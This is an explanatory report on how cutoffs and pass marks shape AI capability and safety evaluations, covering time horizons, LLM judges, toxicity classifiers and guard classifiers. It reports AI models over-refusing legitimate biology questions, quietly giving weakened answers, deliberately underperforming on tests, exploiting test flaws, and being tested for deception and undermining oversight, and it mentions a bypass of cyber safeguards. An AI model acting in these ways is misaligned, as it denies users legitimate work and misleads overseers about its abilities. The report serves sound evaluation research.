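An average also depends on which tasks go into it. A model that scores 0.95, 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50 on five tests averages just over 0.60, but without the first test it would average 0.52. Oh (2026), in *Position*, looked for this kind of weakness in the rankings on ten public leaderboards by comparing leading models in pairs and checking whether the winner had more than a negligible lead, won on most tasks and would stay ahead without a few of its best datasets. More than half of the comparisons failed at least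 one check. On one widely used knowledge test, the rankings were as fragile with all 57 subjects as with 7, so adding similar tasks may not make rankings more reliable.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures AI progress by *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. The length is the time a human expert needs, which is usually much longer than the model takes. METR runs each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

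P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h / 4^(1/b).

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). A rule restricting models that can do "one-hour tasks" would apply to GPT-5 if it required 50% reliability, but not if it required 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method, found a similar fivefold gap for earlier models, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the gap has stayed roughly constant.

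Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. People who need 99% reliability can't use a 50% horizon to judge how long a task the model can handle.

The estimates have become less precise as models have improved. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A cutoff of eight hours, a full working day, would fall between the two best estimates but within both intervals.

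The main reason is a shortage of long tasks that the best models still fail. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and by August 2026 it had published none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

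Changes in the analysis also move the horizon, even when the model stays the same. METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered the figure to 12 after correcting a statistical error. METR (2026) had already re-estimated 14 models with more tasks and new testing software, and most of the new figures stayed within the earlier intervals. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, typically because the model had exploited a flaw in the test. Rejecting 16% of successes would lower a 60% success rate to about 50%.

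The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. For Opus 4.6, that would mean 15 to 18 hours instead of 12. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individual experts differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is a sounder basis for a decision than a fixed number of hours.

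Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A cutoff at 15 minutes would be especially unstable, because a small improvement could carry a model past it.

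AISI's time horizons for hacking depend on the success rate it requires and the number of tokens it allows. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the same token limit. AISI can therefore tell from these tasks that Mythos Preview's horizon is long, but not how long.

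### Refusals and awareness of being tested

A model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same score as one that can't do it. If a model refuses 30% of the time and succeeds in 90% of the remaining attempts, it scores 0.63. Leaving out the refusals raises the score to 0.90. With a cutoff of 0.80, the verdict depends on how the testers count refusals.

Safety training can make an even larger difference. In Anthropic's manipulation test, Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum with reduced safety training but refused to take part with full safety training. AISI likewise turned off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy and says the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

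Which score to use depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy, the developer should not count refusals as failures, because a thief can retrain the model to comply. Refusals do matter when estimating the risk from ordinary users, provided the developer has also tested how easily those users can get around them. A developer that cites the same refusals both as evidence that a model lacks an ability and as a safeguard has counted them twice.

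A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Barnett and Thiergart warn that this could lead developers to adopt weaker security than they need. Extra training can sometimes bring out a hidden ability, but it requires examples of the task done well, which don't exist for kinds of attack that nobody has discovered yet. Barnett and Thiergart don't estimate how much deliberate underperformance lowers scores in practice, so nobody could use their argument to correct a particular result. Running more trials wouldn't help either, because a model that holds back every time will score too low however many trials are run.

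## Cutoffs inside the scoring of harmful and toxic output

A reply can be mildly rude, partly misleading or useful to a criminal only in places, so whether it is harmful is less clear-cut than whether a model has taken over a simulated network. Benchmarks of harmful output therefore usually apply a cutoff to each reply before they produce a result for the model.

### From replies to a harm rate

A grader, which may be a small classifier or a large language model, scores each reply, and the benchmark reports the share of replies that score above a cutoff. For N replies with scores s_1 to s_N and a cutoff t, the harm rate is:

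R(t) = (number of replies with s_i > t) / N

Raising the cutoff can only lower this rate or leave it unchanged. The ten invented chatbot replies used earlier have a harm rate of 60% at a cutoff of 0.25, 40% at 0.50 and 20% at 0.80. Human reviewers found four of the ten harmful, so the 0.50 cutoff gives the right total, but only because its one miss and one false alarm cancel out.

A company that refuses to release a chatbot with a harm rate above 30% is using two cutoffs, one to decide whether each reply counts as harmful and one for the harm rate (the *pass mark*). The example chatbot would pass only with the highest of the three reply cutoffs. Filters that block live traffic use similar cutoffs, but each of their verdicts directly affects a user.

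### Eleven models and a moving cutoff

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 freely downloadable models on 1,052 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive people, game its tests or undermine oversight. Each scenario has checklists of warning signs, such as a false promise in a message. A language model acting as judge marks which signs appear in the reply and in the written reasoning behind it. The score is the weighted share of signs marked, with weights from 0.7 for ambiguous signs to 1 for direct evidence. Under the standard cutoff, a scenario counts as misbehaviour if its score is above 0.3. With ten equally weighted signs, the judge would have to mark at least four.

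The researchers then raised the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.5. The table shows the share of scenarios that counted as misbehaviour for three of the models.

| Model | Cutoff 0.1 | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5 | 48.2% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| glm-4.7 | 89.6% | 70.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.4% | 72.7% | 49.7% |

With a pass mark of 20%, glm-5 would fail at the lowest cutoff and pass at the other two. With a pass mark of 50%, Qwen3-235B would fail at 0.3 and just pass at 0.5. The rates fell smoothly for all 11 models as the cutoff rose, with no gap between safe and unsafe behaviour that would make a natural place for a cutoff. Kumarage and colleagues conclude that choosing a cutoff inevitably means judging how much risk is acceptable.

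Even the ratio between two models' rates depends on the cutoff, so a developer could truthfully advertise any of several ratios. Compared with glm-5, glm-4.7 misbehaved in 1.9 times as many scenarios at a cutoff of 0.1, 4.9 times as many at 0.3 and almost 18 times as many at 0.5.

The order of the models was much steadier. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, stayed above 0.95 for every pair of cutoffs. With 11 models, though, five pairs of neighbours could swap places and the correlation would still be about 0.955. Changing the cutoff therefore does not turn the safest models into the most dangerous ones, but it may change which of two similar models ranks as safer.

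The table includes one such swap. Kumarage and colleagues write that Qwen3-235B had the highest rate at every cutoff, but glm-4.7 had a higher rate in their figures at cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.5. The gaps are only about two percentage points, so the two models are roughly tied.

The researchers chose a cutoff of 0.3 partly because it produced the widest gap between the best and worst models, 58 points. That is a good reason for a benchmark that ranks models, but it has no bearing on how many warning signs make a reply unacceptable. For high-stakes decisions, the researchers recommend looking at several cutoffs.

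### A toxicity classifier with two cutoffs

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses Detoxify, a classifier that scores how toxic a text is, to test how likely language models are to produce toxic replies. The method searches through a model's possible replies, starting with the most probable, instead of sampling them at random, and adds up the probabilities of the toxic and non-toxic ones.

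Suppose the search has found non-toxic replies with a total probability of 0.60 and toxic ones with a total of 0.15. The chance of a non-toxic reply must be between 0.60 and 0.85. In the main experiments, a prompt counts as "risky" if this chance is certainly below 0.9, so this prompt is risky. If the toxic replies had totalled only 0.05, the upper limit would be 0.95 and the prompt would remain undecided. The verdict depends on one cutoff for toxicity and another for probability.

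In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers varied only the toxicity cutoff. They used 318 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, together with instructions that encouraged it.

| Model | Risky prompts at 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 251 | 246 | 242 | 227 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 245 | 241 | 238 | 230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 243 | 232 | 226 | 201 |
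| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of risky prompts fell from 76% to 63%. Moving the toxicity cutoff between 0.5 and 0.6, two values that researchers commonly use with Detoxify, changed each count by at most six prompts. The changes were small partly because a prompt stays risky as long as the replies above the cutoff have enough total probability, so many replies can drop below it without changing the verdict.

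Gemma-3-12B had the largest number of risky prompts at the three lower cutoffs, but at 0.8 it had three fewer than Qwen2.5-14B. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B may be too low at every cutoff, because the search used its whole computing budget on each prompt and undecided prompts do not count as risky.

The choice of prompts can matter more than the cutoff. In the later experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues used different prompts, more varied instructions and a longer search. Qwen3-4B, which had no risky prompts before, had 54 out of 300 at a cutoff of 0.5. How a model picks its words also matters. In a rerun with 52 risky prompts, the number fell to 31 when Qwen3-4B was made to always choose the most probable next word or word piece.

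### When two models change places

Two models keep the same ranking at every cutoff if one always has the higher harm rate. If their rates cross at some cutoff, the ranking reverses there. In an invented example, two models each write 100 replies, and all the replies not shown score close to zero.

| Model | Replies scoring 0.4 | Replies scoring 0.9 | Harm rate at cutoff 0.3 | Harm rate at cutoff 0.5 |
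|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 32% | 2% |
| B | 10 | 8 | 18% | 8% |

Model A is often mildly harmful, and model B is occasionally very harmful. Which one ranks as more harmful depends on the cutoff, and neither ranking is a measurement error. Someone who runs a children's website might prefer B if mild rudeness is the main worry, while someone worried about weapons advice should prefer A. Setting a cutoff favors one of these priorities, even if nobody discusses the choice.

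Something similar may have happened with two models tested by Kumarage and colleagues. At the 0.3 cutoff, DeepSeek-V3.2 misbehaved in 55% of scenarios and GPT-OSS-20B in 59%. When the researchers instead counted every scenario with at least one marked sign, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse, at 74% compared with 67% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the cutoff may not be the only cause of the reversal. For glm-5, 48% of scenarios scored above 0.1 but only 26% had any marked sign, which is impossible if both figures come from the same marks. The second count probably uses only one of the two checklists.

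Neither study varied the cutoff of a grader that judges refusals or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Some replies begin with a refusal and then help anyway, so models could easily differ in how many borderline replies they give. Stable toxicity rankings are therefore weak evidence that rankings on jailbreak tests are also stable.

### Flagging one failure or a majority

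Some graders check a list of criteria and need a rule for combining the results. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) studies how such choices affect safety audits at Microsoft. In its main test, one language model plays a user who talks to the model under audit for up to six turns, and another judges the conversation against ten criteria for deception. A conversation fails if it violates any criterion that applies. The *compliance rate* is the share of conversations that pass.

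This rule makes longer checklists stricter. If a judge wrongly marks each criterion as violated with probability a, and the errors are independent, the chance that a faultless conversation fails on k criteria is:

1 − (1 − a)^k

With a 2% error rate on each criterion, about 10% of faultless conversations fail at least one of five criteria, and 18% fail at least one of ten. Splitting each criterion into two narrower ones could therefore make a model look more deceptive even though its behaviour is the same.

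The alternative is to fail a conversation only if it violates a majority of the applicable criteria. Isolated judging errors then hardly matter, but a model that invents a source and does nothing else wrong will pass. In audits of how models respond to people in crisis, switching between the two rules changed the compliance rate by 8 percentage points. How the simulated conversations provoked failures mattered much more, with the rate for the worst type differing by over 30 points from the rate for a natural mixture of types.

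For deception, the judge mattered most. The table shows three models' compliance rates according to three judges, who each read the same 120 conversations per model.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 under audit | Opus 4.7 under audit | Grok 4.3 under audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge and last when Grok 4.3 is. With a pass mark of 90%, no model passes in the first row and all three pass in the last. Chance explains little of this difference. When GPT-5.5 judged the same conversations five more times, its own rate stayed between 81% and 83%, and new conversations gave rates from 82% to 87%.

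Judges differ partly because they seem to require different amounts of evidence before marking a violation, and this requirement works like a hidden cutoff. Across all 360 conversations, GPT-5.5 marked 125 as failures, Opus 4.7 marked 68 and Grok 4.3 marked 11. Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of the requirement by changing GPT-5.5's instructions. The compliance rate was about 80% when GPT-5.5 was told to mark a violation on any plausible evidence, and rose above 90% when it was told to require unambiguous evidence.

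But strictness can't be the whole explanation. If one judge were simply stricter than another, it would fail every conversation the other failed, and others besides. On the GPT-5.5 conversations, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave nearly equal compliance rates, yet of the 36 conversations that at least one of them failed, both failed only 10. Opus 4.7 more often flagged the model for giving in slightly to pressure from the user, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual errors.

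Changing the judge can alter a ranking that would stay the same under a different cutoff. This is partly because a new judge can change the order of the replies from least to most harmful, while moving a cutoff changes only which replies count as harmful.

Some audits are less fragile. When the researchers tested whether models infer sensitive facts about people, changing the judge, combining rule or conversation type moved the overall rate by no more than about 6 points. They recommend treating a gap between two models as decisive only if it is larger than the shifts that other reasonable choices produce. The same test can be applied to a pass mark: a model with 96% compliance convincingly clears a 90% mark if other reasonable choices move its rate by 3 points, but not if they move it by 15.

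### Perspective and the toxicity of platforms

For years, many researchers measured online toxicity with Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments from 0 to 1. According to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), it closed to new users in February 2026 and shuts down at the end of the year. Researchers will have to replace it, often with large language models, and a cutoff chosen for Perspective may not work for its replacement.

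Wu and Resnick explain in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) that counting the comments that score above a cutoff is a poor way to estimate how many are toxic. The scores may not be calibrated, so the toxic share of comments scoring 0.7 may not be 70%. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, was also trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, while researchers have applied it to Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, where people write differently.

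Suppose 10% of comments on platform A score above the cutoff, compared with 5% on platform B. On both platforms, 60% of the comments above the cutoff are actually toxic, as are 3% of those below it.

- Platform A: 10% × 0.60 + 90% × 0.03 = 8.7% toxic
- Platform B: 5% × 0.60 + 95% × 0.03 = 5.85% toxic

Counting flags ranks the platforms correctly but makes A look twice as toxic as B, when the true ratio is about 1.5. Suppose users of platform B insult each other in slang the classifier misses, so that 8% of B's comments below the cutoff are toxic. The true share of toxic comments on B becomes 5% × 0.60 + 95% × 0.08 = 10.6%. B is now the more toxic platform, although the classifier flags half as many of its comments as of A's.

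Wu and Resnick had people label a sample of comments from August 2021 and used the labels to correct Perspective's scores, rather than relying on raw counts. For comments on news topics in 2022, they estimated that 12.9% were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit. Their method relies on the classifier staying the same between the two periods. Users of an online service can't inspect the model behind it, so they would have to rescore old comments periodically to check whether it had changed.

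### Matching the number of flags

If two classifiers disagree because one flags far more comments than the other, researchers can set each cutoff so that both flag the same share of comments. Yue tested this on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Crowd workers had judged every comment, and at least half of the raters called the comment toxic in 7.6% of cases.

Avalle and colleagues had earlier found that longer conversations are more toxic, using Perspective and checking the result with Detoxify and another classifier, IMSYPP. On Yue's data, Detoxify flags 3.8% of comments at its usual cutoff of 0.6, while IMSYPP flags 37.3% at its usual setting. The table shows how many percentage points the toxic share rises each time the number of comments doubles. Yue measured this both for all the comments under an article and for single threads of replies. "Matched" means that the classifier flags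 7.6% of comments, the same share as the crowd.

| Labels from | Articles, usual cutoff | Articles, matched | Threads, usual cutoff | Threads, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | +0.32 | – | +0.15 | – |
| Detoxify | +0.15 | +0.32 | +0.06 | +0.22 |
| IMSYPP | +1.58 | +0.34 | +0.35 | −0.20 |
| Dynabench | +0.16 | +0.22 | −0.05 | +0.02 |

For articles, matching works very well. The two classifiers that Avalle and colleagues used differ tenfold at their usual cutoffs, but both come close to the crowd's result once they flag the same number of comments. The disagreement came almost entirely from the cutoffs, though someone comparing only the original figures might have attributed it to the classifiers.

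Matching is less reliable for threads because it corrects how many comments a classifier flags, but not which ones. The crowd judged longer threads to be more toxic. With the matched cutoff, Dynabench, a classifier of hate speech, shows the same relationship, but IMSYPP shows the opposite, even though its results at its usual setting agree with the crowd's judgment.

Language models are more likely to wrongly flag a comment as toxic if it addresses another person, and no choice of cutoff removed this bias. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that did not contain "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. Because replies deep in a thread address another person more often, Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels show it falling by 0.12 points. When Yue replaced "you" with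 "they" in a sample of the comments, about two thirds of this error disappeared.

Yue also had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100, and set the cutoff so that Haiku flagged as many comments as the crowd did. The trend was still too high by 0.39 points per level. It remained too high at every cutoff tested, with the share of comments flagged ranging from 2% to 30%.

Another limitation of matching for safety tests is that it requires the true share of harmful replies, which is the number a benchmark of harmful output is supposed to produce. Researchers can use matching to study where toxicity occurs once people have labelled a sample, but not to find out whether a new model is under a pass mark.

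The human labels depend on a cutoff too. Yue counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters said so. By that definition, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.4 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one. Requiring only 30% of the raters lowers this ratio to about 2.0, and requiring 80% raises it to 3.7. A grader tuned to agree with human labels therefore also depends on the share of raters the researchers required.

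## Classifiers that block prompts and replies

The filters used during a conversation are often *guard classifiers*, models that score prompts or replies so that the system can block any that score above a cutoff.

### The path of a request

For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic checks for cyberattacks in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. Conversations it flags as related to cybersecurity go to a separate language model, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

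In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. The first stage flags 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The second stage then blocks 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and 2% of the harmless ones. Together they block about 940 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. The false positive rate is 0.1%, yet more than half of the blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are far more common.

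A system can refuse a blocked request or pass it to a weaker model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests to Fable 5 that the classifiers flagged, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

The best cutoff depends on whether the system refuses a flagged request or falls back to a weaker model. Suppose letting a harmful request through does 990 units of harm, a needless refusal does 10 and a needless fallback does 2. To minimize expected harm, the system should refuse requests with more than a 1% chance of being harmful (10 / 1,000), but fall back at about 0.2% (2 / 992). The cutoff can therefore be lower when the weaker model gives useful answers, provided it can't help an attacker much.

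Fortune (2026) reports that, at launch, Fable 5 handled requests about cutting-edge AI development differently, by giving deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. A hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one, because the user may rely on the poor answer and has no reason to try another model or complain. After a backlash, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that flagged requests went to an Opus model instead.

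### Why guards often use the wrong cutoff

Many guards are language models that classify text as "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability they give to "unsafe" serves as the score. Developers usually set the cutoff at 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice on prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Two models fine-tuned as guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, reached their best F1 near a cutoff of 0.1, and their F1 fell as the cutoff rose.

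F1 combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful cases that the guard flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. But it gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and it depends on how common harmful requests are. The next table shows one hypothetical guard at two cutoffs, first on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful and then on live traffic where one in a thousand is.

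| Cutoff | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | F1 on the benchmark | F1 on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The low cutoff has a higher F1 than the high cutoff on the benchmark but a lower one on live traffic. Neither result is enough to choose between them, because the choice also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In a million live requests, the low cutoff catches 300 more harmful requests but flags 48,951 more harmless ones. It is therefore the better choice if a miss is more than about 163 times as bad as a false alarm, even though its F1 on that traffic is close to zero.

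The cutoff at which F1 peaks also gives a clue about calibration, because with calibrated scores it is half of the highest F1 the guard can reach. F1 equals twice the number of harmful cases caught, divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of harmful cases. Flagging one more case that has a probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1.

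Most prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench come from parts with roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful cases. If half the cases are harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so the best cutoff for calibrated scores would be at least 0.33. The two guards' F1 peaks at a cutoff near 0.1, which suggests that they give harmful requests probabilities that are much too low. Lowering the cutoff compensates for this on the benchmark, but a product with different users may need a different correction.

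Changing the cutoff had little effect on the verdicts of Gemma-3-it 27B, a general model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard, probably because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1. The model flagged too many safe requests at every cutoff tested. A developer who wants fewer false alarms from such a guard would have to change its instructions or retrain it.

All three guards were also overconfident about ambiguous cases. Four people labelled each item in one part of the benchmark, and Tasawong and colleagues called an item "sensitive" if there was no clear majority. Criticism of Thailand's royal family, for example, seemed safe to some labellers and unsafe to others. The researchers expected middling scores for sensitive items, but the guards often scored them as clearly safe or clearly harmful. This makes it harder to use the scores to pick out doubtful cases for human review.

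Other failures cannot be fixed by changing the cutoff. The guards separated safe from harmful prompts less well in Southeast Asian languages than in English, and did worst in Tamil and Burmese. In both English and the Southeast Asian languages, they did far worse on requests for content that breaks local norms or taboos. LlamaGuard-3 8B misclassified more than 99% of the cases in which a safe prompt had led to a harmful reply, often by labeling both as safe. It seems to rely partly on the prompt when it classifies the reply.

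### A toxicity filter for biology questions

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested guards for AI models that answer biology questions, including Granite Guardian HAP 38M, a small IBM classifier that detects toxic language. Mahato used 90 legitimate questions to find the lowest cutoff at which each guard could be expected to block no more than 20% of legitimate questions, after a generous allowance for chance. He then tested each guard at that cutoff on 91 other legitimate questions.

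Mahato used 47 sets of prompts to test whether the guards could recognise risk. Each set covered one topic at different levels of risk. *Selectivity* is the share of dual-use prompts that lead to a block minus the share of harmless prompts that do.

| Guard | Model answering | Cutoff | Legitimate questions blocked | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite toxicity classifier | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 4.4% | 0 points |
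| Granite toxicity classifier | o4-mini | 0.20 | 7.7% | 0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as moderator | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.35 | 3.3% | 59.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as moderator | o4-mini | 0.75 | 0% | 27.7 points |

The toxicity classifier met the 20% limit, but it blocked none of the answers to the matched prompts, harmless or dual-use. This makes sense, since instructions for a dangerous experiment can be polite. A lower cutoff probably wouldn't have helped. In the 44 of 47 Gemini sets with long answers to both prompts, the dual-use answers scored slightly lower on average than the harmless ones. If dangerous and harmless answers have the same distribution of scores, any cutoff flags both equally often.

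Truncation may have contributed to the failure, along with measuring the wrong thing. The classifier could read only 512 tokens, and the system cut off most inputs at that length. The classifier could not read both answers in full in any set, so Mahato could not tell how much of the failure was due to truncation. Haiku did much better, probably because it was told to look for help that would enable someone to do something dangerous.

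A guard's cutoff can be poorly determined even when its score is useful. Mahato first set Haiku's cutoff for o4-mini at 0.35, in a comparison of 16 pairs of models and guards. Expanding the comparison to 24 pairs required a larger allowance for chance, which raised the cutoff to 0.75 and cut selectivity from 57.4 points to 27.7, even though the guard and the answers had not changed.

### When the model refuses first

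Even before any added guard runs, models can refuse harmless requests, a fault called *over-refusal*. In Mahato's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of 181 biology questions that the dataset labels legitimate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash and o4-mini refused none. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which multiple human annotators have yet to review.

If P is the share of requests that the model refuses and D is the share of the remaining requests that the guard blocks, the total share blocked is:

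P + (1 − P) × D

With P at 33%, the total can't fall to 20% even if the guard blocks nothing. To reach 20%, a developer would have to lower P, not just adjust the guard's cutoff.

Counting only final outcomes can also give a guard credit for the model's refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 47 dual-use prompts in the matched sets and 21 of the 47 harmless ones, a selectivity of 55.3 points. Adding a guard that looks for particular words and formatting left this figure unchanged. Someone who saw only the final outcomes would wrongly conclude that the guard was highly selective.

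Developers also need a rule for when a guard fails to produce a usable score. Mahato counted such failures on legitimate questions as blocks. This made Haiku appear to block 61.7% of ordinary laboratory questions when it moderated Opus 4.5, although every usable verdict allowed the answer. The blocks all came from badly formatted output, so no cutoff could have prevented them. Allowing requests whenever the guard fails would remove these false positives, but would give attackers a reason to make it fail.

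### Why Fable 5 blocked almost all biology

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, and users saw a notice. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That average is a poor guide to how often the guards intervene for the people most affected. In an invented sample of 1,000 sessions, 30 involve biology, and the guards intervene in 28 of those and in 12 of the other 970. The overall intervention rate is 4%, but the rate for biology sessions is 93%.

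Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so the company released it for other uses and accepted many false positives in biology.

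Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had also sent routine cybersecurity work, such as responding to incidents, to Opus 4.8. His account is based on one person's early tests, but it fits Anthropic's description of its approach.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the guards block even though they are probably harmless. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories:

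| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large share as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, responding to incidents | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The margin is large partly because a miss can do so much harm. But attackers also disguise their requests, which the cost formula doesn't account for. If a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 0.6 to 0.2, the request gets past a cutoff of 0.5 but not one of 0.1. With a low cutoff, someone whose request scores just under it may also reach only low-risk material.

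Anthropic says that soon after launch, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for almost three weeks. According to the company, weaker models could do the same things, and the method had exposed only routine defensive work and no dangerous abilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

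### How Anthropic loosened the guards

On August 7, Anthropic announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the rules for what the guard should block, produced new training data from them and retrained the guard. Unlike raising the cutoff, retraining can reduce false positives without causing more misses, if the new guard is better at separating harmless from harmful requests.

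Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests. But the announcement gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better scores and how much from accepting more risk. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

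Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model has stronger hacking abilities, and its classifiers block more defensive coding than Opus 5's do. They still block less than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

Part of this drop came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often search. Some requests that the guard correctly blocked under the earlier rules are therefore now allowed. The new policy may well be better, but this part of the drop doesn't show that the guard makes fewer mistakes.

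None of the published figures is a false positive rate, which would require the number of harmless requests:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% of sessions | Sessions with at least one fallback, justified or not |
| About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | All biology fallbacks in Anthropic's August tests |
| About 60% fewer cyber interventions | Interventions per Claude Code session, justified or not |

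The September announcement describes the 85% differently, as a reduction in blocks on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. The two reductions can differ. If 900 of 1,000 fallbacks had been for such questions, removing 85% of those would leave 135. With the other 100 unchanged, the total would fall to 235, a drop of 76.5%. Both figures can be about 85% only if nearly all the original fallbacks were for harmless basic questions, or if fallbacks on other biology requests also fell sharply.

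Evidence on misses is also limited. Fable 5.1's guards flagged essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own cyber test. That is reassuring about ordinary harmful requests, but it doesn't show whether the cutoff is lower than it needs to be, because a higher one might have caught the same examples. Anthropic would need to test harder examples, including disguised ones, to find out where misses begin.

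False positives also have a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. This gives Anthropic a reason to loosen its safeguards whether or not the risk has fallen, and makes the missing figures on false negatives more important.

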